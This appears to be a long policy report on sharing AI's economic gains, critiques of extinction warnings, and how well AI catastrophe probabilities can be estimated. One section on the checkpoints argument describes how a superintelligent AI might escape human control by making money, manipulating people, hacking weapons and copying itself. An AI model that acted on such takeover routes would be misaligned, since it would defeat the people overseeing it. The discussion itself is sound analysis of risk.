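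The nearest American precedent is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which the state created in 1976 to save part of its oil income. The fund has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. The dividend was $1,000 in both 1982 and 2025, though it was higher in some years between. Even at its 1982 value, $1,000 would have little effect on inequality, but a family of four receives four payments. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce overall employment in Alaska, although more people worked part-time. But the economists Melissa Kearney and Magne Mogstad, whom Dynan and colleagues cite, argue that most of the payments in such studies were small or made years ago, so it is unclear how far the findings apply to a full basic income.

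Alaska's oil fund had an easier task than a national AI fund would. The oil was under state land, so nobody had to surrender property, and oil companies paid the state in cash, which the fund then spread over many investments. Nolan points out that a national AI fund would hold shares in unprofitable companies whose value is uncertain until they go public. Alaska's experience also weakens the argument that public ownership protects a dividend from politics. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half to help balance the budget, and legislators have argued over its size almost every year since.

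### The windfall clause

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), published by the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a way to share extreme profits without a new tax. A company would make a binding promise, before it knows whether it will succeed, to give away part of its profits if they become enormous compared with the world economy.

Suppose a company promises to share 20% of any annual profit above 1% of world output, which is roughly $1.1 trillion. No company has ever earned close to that, so the promise costs almost nothing today. If the company one day earned $1.6 trillion, it would owe 20% of the $500 billion above the threshold, or $100 billion. That is $294 for each American, or about $12 for each person in the world.

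O'Keefe and colleagues think the clause's main attraction is that signing it costs little. A company that expects to pay nothing may sign for its reputation, and the promise would then bind it if it became extraordinarily rich. Unlike a national tax, the clause could also send money to countries that have no AI companies to tax.

A company could still escape its promise by spending its earnings on expansion so that profits stayed below the threshold, or by moving the business to a subsidiary that had not signed. If ten companies shared an AI boom equally, the industry could earn trillions without any of them owing a dollar. A company could also drop the promise before it owed anything, as OpenAI did. It once capped its investors' returns and promised any excess to its nonprofit, but it gave up the cap in its 2025 reorganisation.

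### Bargaining rights and public computing power

Dividends and windfall payments share out income after companies have earned it. Bargaining rights affect how that income is first split between pay and profit, and can also affect how employers use AI. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early industrial revolution teach us about technology and work* argues that workers are more likely to gain if AI creates new tasks for them, but will still need bargaining and political power to secure a share.

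Hollywood writers used their bargaining power in 2023, when they won a contract after a 148-day strike that stops studios from requiring them to use AI. The strike worked because studios still needed their scripts. If AI could do nearly all of a job, a strike would put little pressure on the employer, so bargaining rights are most useful in the early and middle stages of automation. They also don't directly help people who have already lost their jobs. Supporters of a basic income reply that it would strengthen bargaining too, since people who can pay their rent without a job can refuse a bad one.

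Public funding for computing power gives more people the means to build AI, rather than a share of its profits. Training and testing models requires expensive chips, and most universities and small firms cannot afford many of them. A government can buy chips or rent time on them, then give access to projects that the market neglects, such as a model for a rare disease or an independent test of a commercial system. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot of this kind in 2024, with companies contributing some of the computing time.

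Governments spend much less on AI than companies do. The Congressional Research Service reports that Britain launched a £500 million fund in 2026 to invest in domestic AI start-ups and reduce dependence on foreign AI. That is about 0.1% of what companies were expected to invest in AI in the United States that year. Sums of this size cannot produce a rival to the best commercial models, but they can pay for a good deal of research that uses smaller ones. Ordinary people benefit only when somebody turns that research into a better service, so funding research is a slower and less certain way to share the gains than giving people money directly.

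### Objections and replies

Economists' most common objection to taxing capital is that owners can move it to another country. Dynan and colleagues agree that, unless governments coordinate, a higher tax on capital would raise less revenue and do more harm to growth. Governments can partly address this by taxing things that move less easily. A sales tax depends on where customers live, so an AI company couldn't avoid it by moving its headquarters, but it would hit people on low incomes unless the government exempted a basic amount of spending. The economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, who support a wealth tax on California's billionaires, estimate with a colleague that a permanent version would raise substantial revenue even if some billionaires left.

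Some worry that taxes will weaken investment and so leave less to share. The effect depends on which profits the government taxes. An investor who would build a data centre for a 10% return will still build it if a tax reduces a 40% return to 30%. But investors accept many losses because a few investments earn very large returns, so a heavy tax on those returns discourages risky projects.

Sanders's bill would affect investment more than a truly one-time levy would. Half of all new shares would go to the government, so a company that wanted to sell $10 billion of stock would have to issue twice as many shares as it sold. Recruiting staff by paying them in shares would also become more expensive. Companies or their shareholders might challenge the transfer as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half*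 also lists property rights among the objections to the bill.

Amodei suspects that the conflict between growth and equality will matter less, because powerful AI could make growth so fast that a country could give up some of it for equality and still grow quickly. He argues this even though his own company would pay some of the taxes used to share the gains. His argument assumes a boom that has not yet happened.

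Governments also have to decide when to act. AI's future profits are uncertain, some leading developers lose money, and the Congressional Research Service had seen no evidence of widespread job losses from AI by July 2026. A large programme started now might tax gains that never come. Waiting is also risky. Dynan and colleagues note that much of the American debate about competition from Chinese imports came after the damage to workers had become entrenched. If AI made a small group extremely rich, that group might become powerful enough to block later attempts to share its wealth.

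Laws with automatic triggers avoid much of this dilemma. For example, Congress could decide now that a public fund will start buying shares if capital's share of national income rises above a set level. If the boom never came, the law would cost almost nothing. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes similar triggers, with training grants and wage insurance at 5% unemployment, much larger unemployment benefits at 10%, and new taxes and perhaps a basic income if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels. People may keep their jobs while their pay falls, so Anthropic also wants governments to watch wages and labour's share of income.

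Anthropic has promised $350 million alongside its plan, with $200 million for research on economic policy and $150 million for fellowships. That is about a dollar for each American, so the money's value will depend on what the research finds. A trigger written into law would be a much firmer commitment, although a later Congress could repeal it.

### What Americans think

In July 2026 news outlets reported that nearly seven in ten Americans wanted AI companies to share their wealth. The figure comes from Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), a poll of 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June. Verasight paid for the survey itself, according to its *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026).

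The question was more radical than some headlines suggested, because it was about a proposed law that would make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". Support was 69% among the half of respondents who read that "a Senator" had proposed it, and 64% among the half who saw Sanders's name. With about 845 people in each half, the five-point gap could be due to chance.

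Naming Sanders seems to have mattered more to Republicans. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on* (2026) reports that 59% of them supported the plan without his name and 48% with it. 82% of Democrats supported the unnamed version.

This is good evidence that the idea appeals to people in both parties, but weaker evidence that they would support it through a long political fight. Only 21% of those who saw the unnamed version strongly supported it. The question included no costs or objections, and it had no "unsure" option. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), where people could tick any number of policies on a list, a tax on AI to fund a dividend was the most popular choice, but only 39.9% ticked it.

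People may also prefer work to payments. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey of 12,000 Americans who imagined a future in which machines did almost all paid work. When asked how people should get an income in that future, 39% chose guaranteed public jobs and 31% chose a universal monthly payment.

### Countries that do not build frontier models

American taxes and dividends would not help a farmer in Kenya or a teacher in Bolivia. Most countries have no leading AI company to tax, so for them sharing the gains mainly means being able to use AI well and on secure terms.

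Many people cannot use AI because they lack internet access. Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) quotes the UN secretary-general as saying that a third of humanity is still offline. Marwala (2026), in *The Future of AI Is Everyone's Responsibility*, cites an estimate by two UN agencies that about two thirds of school-age children have no internet access at home. Even where people are connected, a model trained mostly on data from rich countries may handle local languages poorly or misjudge tropical farming. Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, therefore wants poorer countries to develop their own infrastructure and expertise as well as use products made by others.

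Dependence is a problem for rich countries too. Riso argues that the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed how suddenly Europe could lose access to advanced AI. A country can partly protect itself by using open models, which nobody can switch off remotely, but it still needs computers to run them and people who can adapt them.

The UN and China both made offers to poorer countries in July 2026. The UN, which had already set up an international scientific panel on AI, held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where governments and others discussed common rules. Later that month, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China promised training and technology and launched a World AI Cooperation Organization. *Fair access and shared benefits* (2026), an editorial in the state magazine Beijing Review, is the source for the details of the Chinese plans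 and describes them as a way to make AI a public good.

| Initiative | What existed by late July 2026 | What was still a promise |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | The panel itself | Advice that helps countries act |
| UN Global Dialogue | A first meeting | Common standards |
| UN network for AI skills | More than 20 countries had nominated centres | Training and shared expertise |
| UN Global Fund for AI | Nothing yet; recommendations were due "soon" | Money |
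| World AI Cooperation Organization | A founding agreement among 29 countries | Projects and a budget |
| China's training offer | An announcement | 5,000 places over five years |
| China's weather-warning system, MAZU | The system itself | Access for 30 countries |

Neither the UN report nor the Chinese editorial mentions any money that had reached a poorer country. The training offer is also small for its purpose. If 100 countries shared the 5,000 places equally, each would get ten a year. Ten well-chosen officials could improve how a small country buys and tests AI, but they could not train its teachers and nurses.

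The weather system may bring benefits sooner, since forecasts can reach people by radio or text message even if they have never used AI. It would also leave the 30 countries reliant on a Chinese system, much as Europe relies on American models. A country that received the software, data and training to run the system itself would be in a safer position than one that received only the forecasts.

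## What do critics say is wrong with doomsday framing?

Sandboxes, capable regulators and public funds need legislators' time and voters' support. Critics say doomsday framing wastes that time and distorts that support. Their four main charges are that warnings of extinction divert attention from present harms, serve AI companies, present the technology as inevitable, and frighten people into giving up its benefits. The critics include left-wing journalists, civil rights groups and free-market think tanks, so they often want opposite things.

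### Attention taken from present harms

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan complains that discussions of AI and work skip over Amazon's warehouse workers and go straight to whether AI will abolish all jobs. He says handheld devices work out each worker's route, monitor bathroom breaks and automatically fire people who fall behind. He sees the same habit in law, where President Biden's 2023 order on AI mentioned civil rights and labour but put its firmest duties on developers of very large models. Mittelstadt and Wachter similarly urged people to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science".

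The charge that doomsday framing draws attention away from other AI risks is most plausible where attention is scarce. A legislator who hears ten warnings about AI in an hour may remember only three. Extinction will surely be one of them, and the legislator may therefore forget a less dramatic warning, such as that biased models should not be used to decide who gets a mortgage.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but they criticise a calculation that some people use to rank those risks. If 10 trillion people might live in the future, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 10 million lives on average, which is more than a programme certain to save a million people alive today. Loi and colleagues argue that anyone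 who reasons like this can never treat a present harm as equally important, even though work on present harms and long-term risks could in principle go together.

Loi and colleagues also suspect that such calculations give more weight to dangers that are easy to model. Violations of human rights might weaken democracy, and a weakened democracy might fail to cooperate against some later threat to humanity's survival. They find this scenario about as plausible as an AI takeover, but it has more steps and gets less attention. They admit that showing this bias would take more research.

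Price and Connelly, who have both been directors at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, call it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. They add that the two kinds of harm are connected. If addictive algorithms are worsening a mental health crisis, for example, that will make every other threat harder to deal with.

The objection to counting future people also applies to only some of those who fear extinction. Extinction would kill the eight billion people alive now, so someone who gave no weight to later generations could still make preventing it their top priority if it seemed likely enough. Many critics make the separate objection that nobody can estimate how likely extinction is.

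Defenders of the warnings also reply that critics apply the distraction charge selectively. Health care and climate change compete for legislators' attention, yet hardly anyone objects to discussing one because it distracts from the other. Reports of police incompetence don't seem to crowd out reports of police corruption, and may even encourage them. On this view, the two sides are really competing for status, because if the public accepts the warnings, the people who gave them will look wise on every subject and their opponents will look foolish.

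A critic can answer that the comparison assumes both problems are real. If newspapers were full of stories about demons possessing police officers, a campaigner against corruption could fairly call the stories a distraction. Much of the disagreement about distraction is therefore about whether the danger exists. The legislator's short memory would still matter if both dangers were real, but experiments are needed to show whether people's concern works that way.

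### Three arguments, premise by premise

Critics mostly make their case in interviews and opinion pieces, where it can be hard to see which steps the argument depends on. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) rebuilt three common arguments as numbered premises in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They did not try to reproduce any one critic's view, so a flaw in a reconstruction may not be a flaw in what a particular critic wrote. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

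They set out the Distraction Argument like this:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI, it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves, it lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and it leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.
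3. Therefore, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

The argument's conclusion follows from its premises, but Swoboda and colleagues think both premises lack support. Against the first, they argue that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment and also caused the rise in worry. Executives already had money and influence, and companies still respond to present scandals. In February 2024, for example, Google withdrew an image generator that had produced historically inaccurate pictures. Politicians did not behave as the argument predicts either. Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed the one on catastrophic risk.

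On the second premise, they reply that attention to one risk can increase attention to others. They concede that there may be some distraction, because the two concerns sometimes call for different work. For example, removing biased material from training data helps reduce discrimination but may do nothing to prevent extinction.

Their examples end in 2024. They found little sign that companies consistently steered debate towards future risks, but the heads of the largest laboratories did this very publicly in 2026. By then the same executives were asking for government rules, which does not fit the claim that they want to regulate themselves. The reconstruction also leaves out the critics' better arguments, about legislators' memories and the arithmetic of future lives.

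The Argument from Human Frailty holds that ordinary human failings, such as recklessness, greed and believing the hype, are the real source of danger:

1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only in combination with human frailty.
2. If so, people can reduce the threat by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. Therefore, people can reduce the threat in this way.
4. There are good reasons to reduce these frailties anyway.
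5. If steps 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligent AI takes over.
6. Therefore, there is little need to spend much on them.

Swoboda and colleagues say the argument fails mainly at step 5. The need to train careful engineers doesn't mean people should stop studying AI takeovers, and they may have to study takeovers to find out which kinds of carelessness matter most.

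They also doubt step 1. Several researchers might each act responsibly and still produce results that are dangerous when combined. A defender could call that a collective frailty, but then every accident with any technology would count as frailty, and the premise would have almost no content. People may also be unable to correct their failings well enough, and with a superintelligent AI they might get only one chance.

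The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument is more optimistic. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave a short version of it when he wrote that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is to not build one.

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after events had passed several checkpoints.
2. These include building the AI, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and losing the ability to shut it down.
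3. At each checkpoint, people have a chance to step in.
4. Therefore, people can prevent the threat by deciding well.

The third step is the weak one here. Swoboda and colleagues argue that once a superintelligent AI existed, it could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, hack into weapons systems and store copies of itself in many places. The best checkpoint is the decision to build it, but people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and then all agree to stop. No leading laboratory paused after the 2023 letter.

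The case against the later checkpoints depends heavily on Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually every field. An AI that was brilliant at research but poor at persuasion, or that could run only in a few huge data centres, would be easier to stop. The doubt about the earliest checkpoint does not depend on that definition. The 2026 calls for slower progress show that rival companies can agree that there is a danger, but endorsing a general appeal is much easier than stopping work.

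### Advertising, and rules that shut out rivals

A company that says its product could end the world is also saying that the product is very powerful. O'Sullivan argues that a business building "humanity's last invention" can avoid ordinary questions about when it will make a profit, and he thinks this explains why Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI. According to Swoboda and colleagues, the 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that fear of powerful AI makes countries race to develop it, which brings companies more investment and weakens calls for regulation.

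Distant dangers are also convenient for companies because they cost them little. Loi and colleagues argue that if AI stays under control, profits continue, and if it escapes and kills everyone, profits no longer matter. A rule about privacy or working conditions, by contrast, would cost money this year. Lennard is also suspicious of the timing of the chief executives' warnings in September 2026, which came as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

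Some critics ask why people who believe the warnings keep building AI. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that if the industry leaders who signed that year's statement thought current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut their data centres at once. Executives usually answer that a less careful rival would then take the lead. O'Sullivan replies that every company can say this about every other, so "caution becomes recklessness". He has identified a real problem, but it does not show that the executives are insincere, because people can fear a race and also be afraid to drop out of it.

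Critics also say that strict safety rules would favour large AI companies over smaller rivals. If a safety licence cost every developer $50 million a year, it would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked on the same day for strict limits. David Sacks, the most prominent critic to make this accusation, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He prefers to discipline companies through product liability, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Some supporters of regulation share the worry. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks President Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but does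 not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

The warnings would be an unusual form of advertising. Swoboda and colleagues note that powerful industries such as tobacco and energy have typically played down the dangers of their products, because frightened voters demand stricter rules. A company could also demonstrate its model's power without mentioning extinction. Lennard concedes that AI stocks fell in the days after the September warnings, though share prices move for many reasons. The warnings have not obviously won the companies political support either. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) says that by October AI leaders had become a "monumental political liability" in Washington.

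The suspicion of capture is harder to dismiss, but it concerns particular rules, which people can examine one by one. Amodei's plan includes outside audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next. The wait would mostly slow the leading companies, so it would do little to keep newcomers out. Audits could keep newcomers out if small developers had to pay as much for them as large ones. A law could avoid this by exempting small developers or by paying for the audits from a shared fund. Sacks's alternative also has a gap, because no company could pay damages for a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

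### Why a motive does not settle the matter

Several of the best-known warnings come from people who had no product to sell when they gave them. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. According to Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a more than 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade was "not unreasonable". Brauner and Chan stress that more than 100 AI professors signed the 2023 statement.

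Jacob Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic to issue his warning. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested this resignation was "orchestrated". Even if it was, that would not explain why Hinton left another company three years earlier. These people do have some interests, since a professor can gain grants and fame from an alarming subject, but they don't gain from a rule that shuts out Anthropic's rivals.

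People who dismiss the warnings may have motives too. Nick Clegg said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of more futuristic predictions. He was then president of global affairs at Meta, which develops AI. Commercial interest isn't enough to refute a claim, because Clegg and Amodei both had one and they can't both be wrong about whether the danger is serious.

A speaker's motive affects how much a warning counts as evidence. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. A salesman who would warn of it 90% of the time, whether or not it was real, gives the listener no information about the danger, so the estimate should stay at 10%. An expert who would warn 90% of the time if the danger was real, but only 30% of the time if it wasn't, should raise the estimate to 25%. A motive to exaggerate can therefore make a warning worthless as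 evidence, but the listener would need evidence about the danger itself to lower the estimate below 10%.

Price and Connelly want institutions to ignore attacks on a messenger's motives unless those motives bear on whether the advice is credible. They use the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 as an example. The day before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied parts for the booster rockets, warned that the rubber seals could fail in the cold. NASA officials said they were appalled by the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. The shuttle exploded after launch, killing all seven crew. Irritation with the engineers had no bearing on how the seals would behave in the cold. Price and Connelly accept that the comparison with AI is imperfect, because the *Challenger* engineers had identified the part that failed, whereas today's scientists are warning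 about systems that nobody has built yet.

### Technology as fate

O'Sullivan also criticises what he calls "the manufacture of inevitability". Since at least the middle of the 20th century, researchers have repeatedly promised human-level AI within a couple of decades. He thinks such a forecast is useful to companies because the date is close enough to justify huge investments now but far enough away to put off questions about responsibility. Calling "alignment" the central problem adds to the sense of inevitability, because it assumes that people will build superhuman AI and that the difficulty is technical.

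Loi and colleagues object that doomsday framing turns a guess about the future into a fixed condition for every other policy. Governments then ask how to make superintelligence safe instead of whether to allow it and who should decide. Ball adds that the industry has persuaded the public that only its own brilliant men can understand what they have made. The presenter could only say "Wow. Oh my god" when Hinton gave his estimate on television.

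The democratic argument is the most persuasive part of this charge. As O'Sullivan says, citizens can debate transport policy without understanding combustion engines, and they can also decide whether the police should use software to predict crime. Such choices depend on values, and an engineer's values are no better than anyone else's. O'Sullivan wants workers to help decide how algorithms are used to manage them, and citizens' assemblies to have real authority over local uses of facial recognition.

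Some academic writing on extinction does neglect such questions. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that few considered politics or the power of large technology companies. Many compared AI with humans or attributed mental states to it, such as self-awareness. The three researchers conclude that this speculation harms efforts to regulate AI now, but their method could not test that. They selected only papers mainly about existential risk, so they could not see whether these had displaced work on other subjects.

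The charge is unfair if applied to everyone who warns of catastrophe. Nobody would campaign for a permanent ban on superintelligence, as Senator Sanders does, if they thought it was bound to arrive. The charge does fit a company that says it must build dangerous AI because somebody else will. Past overconfident forecasts are a reason to distrust precise dates, but they don't show that the technology will never come. The proposed remedies might themselves give a few people too much power.

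### Determinism in three manifestos

Critics of fatalism can be fatalistic themselves. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared one text from each of three camps. The first was *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence. The second was *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen celebrates rapid technological growth. The third was the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded to study AI's effects on marginalised communities.

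Oldenburg and Papyshev asked four questions about each text: what future it describes, whose interests and values it favours, what role it gives to science, and how much people can still change. The answers differed sharply, except that all three texts described the future as nearly settled unless people adopted the remedy each text proposed.

| Text | What will happen otherwise | What could prevent it |
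|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Superintelligent AI kills or disempowers humanity | Governments agree on a worldwide "off switch" |
| Andreessen | Regulation and fear bring stagnation | Entrepreneurs build freely in open markets |
| DAIR | AI deepens existing inequality | Communities direct research and refuse harmful systems |

"Determinism" may be too strong a word, because each manifesto says that people can change the outcome. A doctor who tells a patient that an infection will be fatal without antibiotics is not a fatalist either. Oldenburg and Papyshev's comparison of the manifestos does show that each text reduces many possible futures to two, and many possible policies to one. Because it covers only one text from each camp, it can't show how common this is, and they do not try to explain how such ideas reach policymakers.

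Oldenburg and Papyshev recommend what they call pragmatic governance, in which governments run pilot schemes, record the harm and benefit that AI actually causes, compensate victims and revise the rules as they learn. People who fear extinction will object that nobody would survive to learn from it. Oldenburg and Papyshev answer that most AI failures so far have been visible and correctable, and that nuclear regulators improved their rules after accidents such as Three Mile Island. They admit that the comparison with nuclear power may not hold. Their approach suits present harms well, but it can prevent a catastrophe only if smaller failures come first and people take them seriously.

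### Benefits lost to fear

Market-minded critics worry more about what frightened governments might ban. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, a primer from the Abundance Institute, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) accept that AI poses real threats and that many of its critics argue calmly, but they object to rhetoric meant to terrify people. They describe news outlets competing to make ever more outlandish claims, until *Time* magazine promoted its June 2023 cover story with the words "THE END OF HUMANITY". They also cite an essay in which MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

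The rule for weighing a regulator's two possible errors shows how fear could do damage. If a tool's possible harm and benefit are equal, the regulator should require a 50% chance that it works. A regulator influenced by warnings of human extinction might think the harm is nine times the benefit and require a 90% chance instead. Many useful tools would fall between the two standards and be rejected, and the people they could have helped would not know what they had missed.

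Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argues that there is no "one" AI to regulate, only a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce and defence. He wants governments to rely mainly on existing laws, changing them where necessary. In support, he notes that President Trump and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, reached similar conclusions in September 2026. But Khan left room for new rules. She said that AI has no exemption from current law and that officials should enforce that law alongside any new efforts. Lind's argument is also weaker for a general-purpose model that is dangerous in many fields at once.

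Sacks also told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, "I think this is becoming a panic". Calling it a panic assumes that the fear is out of proportion, which is the point in dispute. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues list apocalyptic language and calls for sweeping controls as signs of a panic, but both would also appear if the danger were real and people described it accurately. Another of their signs, that panicked writers ignore the downsides of what they propose, is more useful because readers can check it without first deciding how dangerous AI is.

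The policies that worry these critics most have not become law in the United States. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, no government has attacked a data centre to enforce limits on AI, and no general pause has begun. The nearest thing to a lost benefit is the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, but officials were apparently reacting to a flaw in its safeguards, not to a forecast that AI would kill everyone. Fear could still do less visible harm, for example if a hospital avoided a good tool because its patients feared AI.

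### Where the critics contradict one another

| Critic | Main objection to doomsday talk | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|
| Loi and colleagues | It ranks imagined disasters above people's rights | Checks on how AI affects rights, with a say for those affected |
| O’Sullivan | It gives a few companies power over the future | Democratic control of AI, and limits on surveillance |
| Noah | It may let AI companies write the rules | New regulation that the companies do not design |
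| Sacks | It helps leading companies capture regulators | Product liability instead of approval |
| Lind | It treats many different tools as one threat | Existing laws, with changes where necessary |
| Weiss-Blatt and colleagues | It leads to rules that stop useful innovation | Sober analysis instead of harsh restrictions |

Critics disagree most sharply about how the warnings affect regulation. O'Sullivan and the *Nature* editorial say the warnings help companies escape it, while Sacks says they produce too much of it, as do Weiss-Blatt and colleagues. Both could happen if legislators wrote strict rules for frontier models and neglected software that manages workers. But a critic who blames the warnings for both too few rules and too many needs to specify which rules.

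The critics also disagree about what to do if the danger turns out to be real. O'Sullivan's suggestions include international limits on the most dangerous AI research and a requirement that developers show a system is safe before releasing it. Many people who fear extinction also want both, but Sacks and Lind oppose anything like the safety requirement.

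## How well founded are warnings of catastrophe?

Many people who warn that AI could cause human extinction think it probably won't. They argue that even a small chance deserves priority because the loss would be so great. Their case therefore depends on how small the chance is, and critics doubt that anyone can know.

### How a small chance can outweigh a certain harm

The expected value of an outcome is its probability multiplied by how good or bad it would be. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so a 1% chance of it amounts to an expected loss of 80 million lives.

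In an invented example, a government has $40 billion to spend. It could save 400,000 lives through health care, at $100,000 per life, or fund a safety programme that would reduce the risk of extinction by a tenth.

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved by the safety programme | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | 8 million | $5,000 |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 80,000 | $500,000 |

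If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the safety programme saves 20 times as many lives as health care, but if the chance is 0.01%, it saves only a fifth as many. The two options are equal at 0.05%, so the government needs to know whether the true chance is above or below that. It also needs to know that the programme would work, which may be just as hard to establish.

For people who also count future generations, as in the calculation that Loi and colleagues criticise, preventing extinction comes first even if extinction is very unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) compares this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God, however unlikely God's existence, because the possible reward is infinite.

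### Can anyone estimate the probability?

Narayanan and Kapoor say a forecaster can justify a probability in three ways, none of which works for extinction by AI. One is to count similar past events, known as a reference class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution as reference classes, but neither shows whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

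Another way to estimate a risk is to use a reliable model. Scientists can estimate the danger from asteroids although no large one has struck in human history. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to work out how often large ones should happen. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. AI risk depends on future inventions and political choices, for which there is no similarly reliable model.

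The remaining basis for these warnings is personal judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters" spent months trying to persuade one another. Superforecasters are people trained in forecasting who are good at predicting events such as elections.

| Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
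|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The often-quoted figure of 3% is the AI experts' median, about eight times the superforecasters' median. The safety programme in the invented example would be worthwhile at either median, but not at the superforecasters' lowest estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters more than the AI experts, but think even the superforecasters' figures could be far too high.

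Past success on ordinary questions can't show whose forecast of catastrophe to trust, because those questions hardly test how well someone judges very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. They calculate that telling the two apart with 95% confidence would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

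They also suspect that the estimates are too high because people who already fear AI are more likely to study its risks. They set aside possible errors in the other direction because, they argue, anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom has to justify it. A ban on open models, for example, would burden many people, and a government could not justify it to them with a guess.

One reader of the essay replied that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident of this. Their objection to risk estimates is a better argument against precise figures than for thinking the danger is small.

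### How low should the bar be?

In *Big bang, low bar*, Huw Price supports a low bar for taking extreme risks seriously by pointing out that institutions already adjust their standards to how harmful a mistake would be. An emergency department investigates many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing one could be fatal. A criminal court accepts the opposite error, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

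Price suggests commercial aviation as a crude guide to how safe AI should be. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He thinks a danger to the whole species should be no more likely than that. By this standard, even a 0.01% risk would be a thousand times too high.

Price answers the complaint that there are no statistics on AI risk by noting that the engineers who warned about the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large trials to draw on either. Estimates in risk management are often rough and disputed, but people still have to choose, because doing nothing is also a choice.

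Price and his critics are partly answering different questions. He asks when a danger deserves serious attention, while Narayanan and Kapoor ask when it justifies limits on people's freedom. A hospital may test everyone with chest pain but operate on only a few. Similarly, limited evidence is enough to justify studying AI catastrophe and watching for signs of it, but a ban needs stronger evidence.

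Price is less convincing on "Pascal's mugging", the objection that his principle would let anyone block anything by imagining a big enough disaster. He replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny, but Narayanan and Kapoor reject those claims.

### What 272 experts expected by 2030

In a more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about many kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their minds. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025.

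The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

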